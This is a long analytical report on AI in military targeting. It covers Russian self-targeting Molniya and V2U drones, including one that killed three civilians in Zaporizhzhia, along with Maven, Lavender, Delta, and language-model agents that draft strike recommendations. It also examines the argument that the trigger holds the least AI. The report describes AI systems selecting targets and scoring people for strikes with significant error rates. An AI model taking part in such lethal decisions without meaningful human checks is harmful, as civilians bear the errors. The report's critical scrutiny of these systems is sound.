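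The Molniya resembles a large model aeroplane and is cheap and simple enough to assemble in many small workshops. The common Molniya-2 version usually carries three to five kilograms, according to VietNamNet's *UAV ván ép giả rẻ Molniya*. Three days after the warning, about six drones flew into Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. The main source for what happened next is Kramer's (2026) *New York Times* investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

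Operators had programmed one of the drones to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, its software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, died in hospital. Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, also died of their injuries. The first official reports gave two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026).

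Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI causing civilian deaths. Many headlines dropped the qualifications. Her statement doesn't cover soldiers' deaths or other countries' drones.

Investigators found that the Molniyas they recovered in Zaporizhzhia had video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers from the same family as the older one that Ukrainian forces found in a Lancet in 2023. Ukrainian officials said the module from the attack was unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images that let the drone follow landmarks and the code that listed the kinds of object it was trained to attack. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual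 reality to track specific objects". If the training images were simulated, the software may have had little exposure to real streets.

### Which decisions did people make?

| Decision | Who or what made it | Basis for saying so |
|---|---|---|
| To send these drones to Zaporizhzhia that day | Russian commanders and operators | The attack itself |
| To fly to this petrol station | Operators, before launch | Ukrainian officials and experts |
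| Which types of object to attack | The people who trained and loaded the software | Officials' reading of the code |
| How to stay on course | Software, using terrain pictures that people had loaded | Officials' reading of the module |
| Which object at the station to hit | Software, most likely choosing a propane tank | Inference from the code, since the drone never got there |
| How to get past the apartment building | Either the software or the programmed route | Unknown |
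| When to detonate | Probably an impact fuze, the physical firing mechanism | The explosion at the wall |

The phrase "guided entirely by AI" overstates the machine's part, because people made the choices that put a bomb over a residential street. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming its trial drones at pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. If so, the operators intended to hit a civilian business, and better recognition software would have helped them hit it more reliably.

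The three people died because the drone did not get past a building, which is a failure of navigation or flight control. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the software mistook them for a propane tank. A pilot with live video might have steered round the building, or called off the attack on seeing people below, but pilots crash drones too. Some experts told Kramer that weapons with AI should be safer than artillery shells, which fall without detecting what they will hit. That argument seems weaker when the comparison is with a piloted drone. The officials do not mention any check for bystanders in the Molniya's code.

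There is also some doubt about whether this drone selected a target in the Pentagon's sense. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only refined the point of impact, much as the Naval Strike Missile chooses where to hit a ship. The drone would then arguably be semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the operators supplied a type and a place, and the software chose the object. That would make this a bounded search and the weapon autonomous. Hindustan Times takes the second view, saying that the operators designated no target. The answer depends partly on what the drone would have done if the station had had no tanks, or if it had recognised a tank in a yard on the way, and neither the officials nor the experts have said. The code they describe lists types of object rather than one station's tanks, which suggests a bounded search, though over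 a very small area.

### How much rests on Ukrainian officials

*New York Times* reporters saw the debris of two Molniyas and photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that these were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so readers depend on Ukrainian officials and the investigators who examined its module for an account of what it contained. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian translation of the investigation, reports that three sources, all on the Ukrainian side, said the drones gave off no radio signals: the regional military governor, the city's air-defence commander and an air-defence crew on duty that day.

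A drone without an antenna could be following a fixed route on autopilot, as Antena 3 also explains, so a missing antenna does not prove that the drone chose its own target. According to the investigation, a drone on a fixed route would not need an Nvidia chip, but this chip, like the one in the Lancet, might have been used only for navigation. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The list of target types in the code is better evidence, but outsiders have only the officials' description of it.

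The account is technically coherent, and the city has acted as if it were true. According to Tom's Hardware, Zaporizhzhia now has about 390 kilometres of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheets propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. This drone could probably select a propane tank by itself, though no public evidence proves it.

### The V2U, the later Molniyas and Ukraine's own trials

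Before the Molniya, the drone analysts most often called autonomous was the V2U, another Russian fixed-wing model, in combat since February 2025. It also carries Jetson Orin. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says the V2U navigates by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, a method Ukrainian intelligence attributes to satellite navigation jamming. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* quotes the same agency as saying the V2U identifies and selects targets by image recognition.

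Other sources describe the V2U's autonomy more narrowly. An analyst quoted by United24 Media says the drone uses machine vision for terminal targeting, like the seeker in a homing warhead. Ukrainian air-defence experts told the *New York Times* that Russia began testing self-targeting on the V2U a few months before its first AI-guided Molniya flights in May 2026, and that some of the V2U tests involved only the final approach. By that chronology, the V2U had already been in combat for many months when the tests began. Different V2Us may have carried different software, so the drone may have been autonomous on only some flights.

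Use of the Molniya has apparently grown since July. In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, Beskrestnov, the official who gave the July warning, says that Ukrainian forces detect dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector. It is unclear how many of those drones anyone has taken apart. He also says that a drone launched from Crimea found and struck a specific target at a port by itself. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Some of these systems run on a Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist's computer, or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Kryzhanivska also cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who thinks Russia is using daytime raids on Kyiv to calibrate its optical terminal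 guidance, with civilians' videos showing where the drones hit. Terminal guidance could mean only that a drone steers itself onto an object that someone has already picked.

Ukraine has gone beyond target lock too. In an interview for *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, the defence minister until July 2026, described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but was not mass-producing it. Fedorov said the targets were fuel stores and military equipment, and that no civilians died. No independent account of those strikes has appeared, and Fedorov is not a neutral source, since he named this weapon among the technologies that might tempt a former minister into the private sector.

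These trials seem to conflict with a Ukrainian government rule, reported by HuffPost Greece, that prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Read literally, the rule would forbid the target lock that Ukrainian units use every day. Perhaps it covers only the choice of target and exempts experiments. Kokhanovsky said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule.

### Do these drones hit more often?

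Drones that pick their own targets probably hit more often, at least with target lock, but the public evidence is thin. The Fourth Law claims that its TFL-1 module, which costs from $150 and bolts onto another maker's drone, raises hit rates two to five times. Hindustan Times, which reports the claim, cites no trial to support it and gives no starting rate. The starting rate matters because a fivefold improvement is possible only if the ordinary drone hits no more than 20 per cent of the time. A unit that already hits half its targets could at most double its rate.

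Even the low end of the claimed improvement would justify buying the module, which adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone. If the hit rate doubles, the cost of each hit falls by 40 to 45 per cent, counting only the drones. The module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate by a fifth, say from 20 per cent to 24. Armies therefore have good reason to buy it even if the evidence is statistically weak.

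Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. That figure counts hits but not attempts, so flying ten times as many guided drones could produce the same increase with no improvement in accuracy. In trials that month, the ministry required each drone to lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Hindustan Times reports the requirement but not how many drones met it. The Bumblebee's maker reports more than 1,000 combat missions but gives no hit rate.

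A useful comparison would count every launch of drones with and without terminal guidance, against similar targets and under the same jamming. Neither army has published one. For bounded or free search, a test would also have to record how often the drone hit a target the operators would have chosen, because a hit rate alone would include strikes on the wrong lorry.

### Has anyone fielded full on-board autonomy?

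In mid-2026, before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia became public, CSIS concluded that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia had come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means less than "end-to-end". Under the paper's standard for end-to-end autonomy, a person gives the drone a goal, and the drone plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target, and decides how to strike it.

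No publicly documented drone meets that standard. The Zaporizhzhia Molniya could apparently navigate by landmarks and recognise a tank, but operators chose its destination and loaded its terrain pictures, and other people decided what it would look for. Kokhanovsky's quadcopters flew to an area that a unit had picked. Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, likewise says in Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* that the Russian technology does not amount to full autonomy at every stage of an operation. On its own terms, the CSIS judgement still holds in December 2026, although the reports from Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia make it less secure than it was in the summer.

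Militaries have already fielded autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions, which are far broader. The decades-old Harpy fits them. If Beskrestnov's figures are even roughly right, dozens of Russian drones that can pick their own targets now fly in the Zaporizhzhia sector every day.

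## What does AI do before anything is launched?

The operators who sent a Molniya to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had already chosen the target, the weapon and the destination. In a large headquarters, many people share that work and may handle hundreds of targets a day. Software now does part of almost every step. Much of what journalists call AI warfare in Gaza and Iran happens on office computers before anyone launches a weapon.

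### How data moves through a targeting staff

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find targets and organise strikes. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video with AI. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. Much of what is publicly known about the system therefore comes from people who make or use it.

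Maven first combines data on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Before Maven, analysts might have had to collect printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, they would have more than thirty times as much time for analysis. That gain would come largely from converting file formats and building a good map, which don't require a trained model.

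Next, trained models detect possible targets. Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. In Maven, image-recognition models first put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the label.

The models make many mistakes, especially in unfamiliar places. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps were correct 84 per cent of the time. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other terrain. Neither percentage separates missed targets from false alarms, which could put a lorry driver on a target list.

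Nominating a target is a decision with legal consequences, so a yellow box is not yet a target. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, an American cell in Europe passed detections to Ukrainian forces, who sometimes acted on them within seconds. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg journalist who wrote *Project Maven* (2026), says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the Americans gave these detections a name that fell just short of the legal definition of a target. The choice of name did not affect the software's output.

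Once a user has selected a target, Maven lists the weapons within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, and the request goes up the chain of command. For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) watched the 18th Airborne Corps develop this process in exercises and interviewed many of the people involved. CSIS's and Probasco's accounts suggest the following division of labour.

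| Step | What Maven does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the data | Shows the feeds on one map | Decide which feeds to let in |
| Detect and identify | Labels possible targets in images and video | Confirm or reject the labels |
| Nominate | Records the object and its location | Choose which detections to put forward |
| Check lawfulness | Shows friendly forces and civilians nearby | Judge whether an attack would be lawful |
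| Rank the targets | Little public detail | Set the priorities |
| Match a weapon | Proposes and ranks the options | Pick one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | Give the human authorisation |
| Assess the result | Shows new images and stores the assessment | Judge the damage |

Tools elsewhere do similar work. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also lists software that estimates collateral damage and software that drafts and tests courses of action. If a lawyer relies on a computed estimate of civilian deaths, software also does part of the lawfulness check, even though a person signs it.

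### Maven in exercises and in Iran

Maven's supporters most often cite a figure from the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026) still uses the comparison. But Probasco's original study does not specify on which measure of performance the two cells matched, and it omits details of the system because the army still uses it. The exercises end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, so misidentifying a target would not kill anyone.

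Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. According to Manson, the total reached about 6,000 within ten days and 7,800 by late March 2026.

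These totals count targets struck, but don't show how many of them Maven found. Drone Wars' *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes an account in which staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets, so many were probably already on lists. The totals also don't show how many targets were what the staff believed them to be. One US strike on the first day hit a school in the city of Minab.

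Maven's part in even a single attack is hard to establish. In 2019 US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, a Syrian village. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home, a claim the US military rejected. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The AI-enhanced kill chain* (2022) reports that the US Air Force announced its own first use of AI in a live kill chain in September 2021, two years after Barisha.

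The Pentagon classifies the number of strikes that Maven has aided, and it may not have a full record. In February 2024 American strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally. When *The Independent* and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm in war, asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. Without a record that links detections to strikes, nobody can work out how often the whole process goes wrong.

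Shabibi tried a rougher test in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The article's headline makes a stronger claim, that Maven's introduction was associated with more harm. But the Trump administration had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so this association doesn't show that the software caused the harm.

### Gospel and Lavender

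Israel's two best-known systems are Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which proposes people. According to Dawn's *AI on the battlefield*, Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on data such as family ties and intercepted calls.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* in 2023 and 2024. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza, although the number depended on the threshold the army chose. Staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

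The numbers now circulate without that background. In Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), the technology journalist Jacob Ward reduces them to "approved kills in 20 seconds, 10% error rate accepted". Taken at face value, a 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names means 3,700 people wrongly marked, though not necessarily attacked. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could get through the list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The error rate also depends on the army's view of who belonged to Hamas, and it counts only errors about membership, not the neighbours, relatives or other people in the building.

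Commanders, not software, decided how much checking a name needed. *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (The Progressive, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that the army normally required two pieces of human intelligence to validate a target, cut this to one at the start of the war, and at times required only that the target be male. Commanders also decided how much civilian harm to permit. Common Dreams cites a *New York Times* finding that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and 500 a day, and that the army lifted the daily limit after a few days. With those limits, Lavender could still have contributed to a very large number of civilian deaths even if it had made no errors.

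The Israeli army disputes the officers' account. It said in 2024 that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. That description is hard to reconcile with a system that scores people, but in both accounts a person approves the target. The accounts differ over whether that person examined the evidence or just the name. The army has not published its own error rate, so the disputed figures are the only ones available.

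Language models also play a part in this. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, describes an Associated Press investigation which found that Israeli translation software had confused "payment" with "payload" in intercepted Arabic. The error put people on a target list before somebody caught it.

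Evidence about Israel's use of these systems in Iran is much weaker. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, pointed to the bombing of a place in Tehran called Police Park, which has nothing to do with the police. Parsi inferred that AI had chosen it and that nobody had checked. That is possible, but a human analyst could make the same mistake.

### Delta and its Russian counterparts

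Ukraine's Delta is mainly a coordination system. It began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas, and developers added functions as units asked for them. CSIS reports in *Defining Autonomy* that Delta now takes in drone and satellite images, sound from microphone networks, radio-jamming data, allied intelligence and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. It helps distinguish friend from foe, carries secure messages, streams live video that AI analyses and keeps friendly drones out of each other's way. That last task is a huge job in itself, because Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

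CSIS regards this as Delta's advantage over Maven, which was built for intelligence and targeting rather than for directing thousands of drones in real time. The US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that Delta joined "every single drone, every sensor, and every shooting platform" in one network. He was contrasting it with fragmented American software and may have overstated Delta's reach. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, still describes a single network overseeing the battlefield as a future development. O'Brien reports in *We Are On A Twin-Track Road To An AI Battlefield* that Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years.

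CSIS gives no figures for how many targets Delta's AI detects, how often it is wrong or how many of its detections lead to strikes. In the typical drone mission that CSIS describes, a commander decides whether to engage. CSIS's account shows that software can coordinate a drone war, but it provides little evidence about whether AI can choose targets well.

Russia has two counterparts to Delta, Svod and Glaz/Groza. It is hurrying to build Svod, after its military theorists named Delta as a clear Ukrainian advantage. Russian drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a set of programs that civilians developed to meet demand from the front. According to CSIS, Russia has more or less shelved a top-down command network it had pursued for twenty years. There is even less public information on Svod and Glaz/Groza than on Delta. CSIS does not report how much AI either contains, and a program can pass a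 drone's coordinates to an artillery battery without any trained model.

### What language models and agents add

An image recogniser labels objects, whereas a language model can search documents and draft an answer to a question in ordinary English. This makes language models useful for the paperwork and planning around a strike. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that these models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections from image recognisers.

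Palantir's documents describe separate tools for analysing uploaded files, building interactive assistants, and creating functions without writing code. One feature searches the rules on what intelligence Americans may share with allies. It could save days in a process known to be slow, though it doesn't select targets. Anthropic's Claude has powered Maven's language features, but Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over limits on Claude's use.

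Accounts differ on how close these models come to choosing targets. Manson says they don't find the targets in Iran but speed up the processes that lead to a decision. Khlaaf says Claude is making targeting recommendations through Maven. Both could be right. A model can suggest which of 300 detected vehicles to attack first, and so affect who is hit that day, without having found any of them.

An unnamed official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that this allows the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. Nobody has published a test of these speed gains, and the Iran campaign ran much more slowly. After the first day's 1,000 targets, Manson's figures imply an average of about 550 a day until the tenth day. If staff could process 5,000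 a day, something else limited the campaign, perhaps the number of aircraft and missiles or a shortage of targets worth hitting.

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out several steps by itself, using other software along the way. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would keep human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried. In March, Palantir had published an example in which detections from a drone went into Maven, and an agent interpreted them and recommended what to do next.

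The main change is that an agent can start work without being asked, whereas a chatbot only responds to questions. Staff could set up an agent to respond to each new detection by requesting a second drone, comparing the pictures, choosing a missile and drafting the strike request. Each step is small, and a commander could still refuse the request. But the commander would be judging a finished proposal without having seen the vehicles that the agents ruled out. Stanley did not specify which steps agents may complete without human approval.

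Errors can also accumulate. Khlaaf describes military AI as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. If four algorithms in a row are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent and go uncorrected, all four will be right in only 66 per cent of cases. Khlaaf puts the real accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60 per cent and considers the result little different from indiscriminate targeting. That conclusion would follow if staff passed on the output unchecked, which Khlaaf believes they often do. A second sensor that contradicts the first can stop an error from being passed on, and so can an analyst with enough time to check.

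### The 2026 targeting doctrine

A new chapter on the future in the April 2026 US targeting doctrine describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor. According to Bloomberg, the chapter also says that faster wars and rivals' progress in AI may require US forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

Elsewhere, the authors are more cautious. They warn against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and they hold commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. They also say that AI in targeting requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the doctrine does not supply. They think AI could improve accuracy by comparing data from several sensors to corroborate a report. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg they would like software to check targets against public maps and flag anything odd for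 a person to review. Such a check might have flagged Police Park, if a bad label was the problem.

The line between current and future practice is less clear than the doctrine implies. In Barisha, the first step towards the attack on the car was a detection by Maven that nobody had asked for at that moment. This drew attention to the car, and a person then initiated the attack. Whether AI already "initiates actions" therefore depends on whether putting a box round a car counts as an action.

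In the Pentagon's response to Bloomberg, an official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second statement can be true without covering the Phalanx gun, which autonomously selects and strikes targets using fixed rules rather than AI.

Senior officers also describe the future differently. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". General Chris Donahue, who pioneered Maven's use in Ukraine, told Manson that "all this stuff will become automated". The two statements are compatible if Donahue meant everything before the final decision. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, commanders similarly distinguish AI that supports the kill chain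 from AI that controls it.

### Do people take part in only two steps out of six?

In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an illustrated account of a fictional strike. The AI Now Institute says it shows how armed forces hand life-and-death decisions to flawed technologies. The Russian technology site SecurityLab reported on it in *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* (2026), stating in the headline that AI already controls four of the six stages of a strike.

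SecurityLab attributes the figure to a recent book on American military AI, presumably Manson's. Airwars and AI Now did not measure it. In some operations, people took a direct part in two of six stages and partly oversaw another, while the other three ran automatically. The headline's count of four machine-run stages includes the partly supervised one. The headline also omits the words "in some operations", and SecurityLab doesn't identify the operations or say how common they were.

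The number also depends on how someone divides up the work. Airwars's six stages are data collection, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment, which do not match the six steps of the US kill chain. Probasco uses a third list: identify, locate, filter for lawful targets, prioritise, assign to firing units, and fire. Two personal websites each assign four of Probasco's six steps to AI, but not the same four. They disagree about filtering for lawful targets, the step with the greatest legal weight. chorrocks, in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, leaves it to people, while heltaher includes it among the steps that software automates or speeds up. Neither site is strong evidence.

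People take part in the invented strike almost from the start. Software flags a disused community centre, detects a phone entering the area and translates a text message as "launching soon". The analyst has doubts about the translation, but the duty translator is unavailable. Another program gives the phone's owner, Christo, a risk score of seven out of ten, exactly the threshold for treating him as an enemy fighter. The analyst has three minutes to review social media posts, call records and camera sightings, skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. A commander signs off and sends a surveillance drone.

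The story is fiction, although Airwars says armed forces already use all the technology in it. It illustrates a possible failure but doesn't show how often such failures occur. People take part in most of the process, but the analyst who confirmed Christo's score would not count as human involvement if that requires being able to read the original message in time.

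## Is the trigger the part with the least AI?

In the fictional strike on Christo, software had shaped the analyst's view of him before anyone could have fired. Some critics conclude from cases like this that the debate about "killer robots" focuses on the wrong stage of the process. In Reason's *AI Warfare Is Boring but Deadly*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman says the image of the Terminator hides how data-driven warfare already threatens people. The article predicts that bureaucrats will kill more people than robots will. The idea dates back to at least 2021, when E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* counted, among lethal autonomous weapons, networks in which AI does essential support work and a person operates the weapon at the end.

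The argument has five steps:

1. A strike consists of separate tasks: finding possible targets, classifying them, ranking them, authorising an attack, and releasing and detonating a weapon.
2. Trained models are most useful for finding, classifying and ranking, because those tasks involve picking out patterns in large amounts of messy data.
3. Releasing and detonating a weapon takes a yes-or-no signal and a switch, which need little or no AI.
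4. Software that finds, classifies and ranks targets determines what people see, and so shapes what they decide.
5. Rules and public attention that concentrate on the trigger therefore miss the places where machines shape the decision most.

The claims about engineering are mostly right, and the claim about influence is plausible. Geairon (2026), writing on the ICRC's law and policy blog, says decision-support systems structure what decision-makers can foresee, compare and justify. But the amount of AI in a task is not the same as its influence on the outcome. Combining 179 data feeds on one map may take a lot of computing without changing anyone's mind, while a score of seven out of ten can get Christo killed. Someone could therefore accept all the engineering claims and still think the trigger matters most. The answer also depends on what "trigger" and "AI" mean.

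### Which trigger?

The claim is best supported if "trigger" means the physical firing mechanism. The fuze in the invented missile was a simple switch, and nobody has reported a trained model inside the fuze of any weapon described so far. If "trigger" means the human authorisation, the claim is true almost by definition, since a commander's approval is not AI. It would be more useful to know how much of the information the commander relied on came from a model. The claim is hardest to judge if "trigger" means the release command, which can come from a person, a fixed rule or a model's score.

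Writers often shift between meanings of "trigger". Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (2015) divides a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. It says that a South Korean sentry gun has no autonomous trigger but that precision-guided munitions do. For the gun, "trigger" must mean the release command. But a crew releases a guided munition, so in that case the word presumably means detonation.

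JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as attacking "without a human pulling the trigger". It then mentions the Bullfrog, a system the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026 that tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. Even with automatic aiming, a marine could still give the command to fire.

### Four meanings of "AI-intensive"

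The simplest measure is the number of arithmetic operations a task takes, but this captures computing in general rather than AI. Radar processing and ballistics also take a lot of arithmetic, and they can be done without a trained model. By this measure the trigger looks trivial, because a small image recogniser performs roughly ten billion operations on each picture, whereas comparing its score with the confidence threshold takes one.

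A better test is whether a system could still do a task without the trained model. Maven would still show a map but not the yellow boxes, and a contact fuze would work as before.

Training data is a third possible measure, but it can be misleading. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile that can lock onto stationary targets by itself in an emergency. Its software learned from more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this equals only about nine hours of cinema film, and question whether it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is a little unfair, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical and engineers can choose more varied pictures. The American company Clearview AI says it has collected 10 billion images for its face-recognition system, about 12,500 times as many as the missile's software learned from.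 It has offered the system to Ukraine, where Wood and colleagues expect its uses to include identifying the dead and screening people at checkpoints.

The last meaning is judgement handed over, which is how much of a decision the software makes in place of a person. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public opinion in nine countries, separates this from a system's direct involvement in lethal force. The amount handed over ranges from software offering options that people can reject to software acting without anyone's approval at the time. People can hand over a lot of judgement to a system that contains no AI, as they do when they let the Phalanx gun's fixed rules decide whether to shoot. Of the four measures, this one matters most to the argument's conclusion, because it is about who decides.

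### The claim applied to actual systems

| System | Where trained models work | What gives the release command | Judgement handed to software | Is the trigger the part with the least AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, with a crewed missile battery | Detecting and labelling objects; searching and drafting text | The crew, after a commander's authorisation | Which objects people notice and which weapons they see first | Yes |
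| Lavender, with a piloted aircraft | Scoring people, by the intelligence officers' account | The pilot | Which people the army considers attacking | Yes |
| Drone with target lock | Following the object in the video | The pilot, by committing the drone | Steering over the last stretch | Yes |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Nowhere | The gun's computer | Whether an object is a threat and when to fire | The question doesn't arise, since no part has any |
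| Harpy | None needed | A match with a stored radar signal | Which radar to attack | The question doesn't arise |
| Loitering munition with an image classifier | Classification, often detection and tracking | The classifier's score, once it passes the threshold | Which vehicle to attack | Only if "trigger" means the fuze |
| Zaporizhzhia Molniya | Recognising objects and perhaps navigating | Probably the on-board software | Probably which object at the petrol station to hit | Only if "trigger" means the fuze |
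| Computer-timed rifle sight | Possibly following the target | The sight, after the soldier squeezes the trigger | A fraction of a second's timing | Roughly, since the timing is ballistics |

The claim holds best for large headquarters that send ordinary weapons against targets that software has helped to find. Even there, "least" is too strong, because two tasks in NATO's targeting process may contain as little AI as a fuze, and both come long before anyone fires. According to Sari, the North Atlantic Council, in which the member governments sit, defines which sets of targets staff may consider. Staff later assess whether the intelligence on a target is accurate and its sources credible, which Sari thinks is hard to automate because it takes qualitative judgement.

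Recognition also happens more than once. Under the same doctrine, tactical operators must make a positive identification just before they engage, to confirm that the object is the target their headquarters approved. A trained model is well suited to this task, which comes right before the release command. Sari finds automation at every stage of targeting, from discovery to execution.

### When a score starts the attack

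In a loitering munition with an image classifier, selection and firing merge, because a score above the threshold starts the dive. The argument is still literally correct, since the release command is a single comparison in ordinary code and all the AI comes earlier. But the score is the comparison's only input, so if the model is wrong, nothing else in the munition will stop the attack.

A 2015 post on Duck of Minerva considered weapons that have learned to recognise targets and can't check with a person. It raised the question of how accurate they must be before they may fire, whether 50, 80 or 99 per cent. Choosing that threshold is a large part of the decision to fire, though the threshold itself is not AI.

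People disagree about whether a machine decides anything in such an attack. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats the Bakhmut test and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia as evidence that laws written for human decisions no longer fit. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog, argues instead that an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that people wrote, so people control the weapon through its software, even if nobody can intervene during the attack.

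That description fits a Phalanx well but a trained classifier less well, because nobody wrote down the criteria the classifier applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, draws the same contrast. The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems follow fixed if-then rules, so engineers could trace what went wrong after fatal accidents, but this is much harder to do with a trained model.

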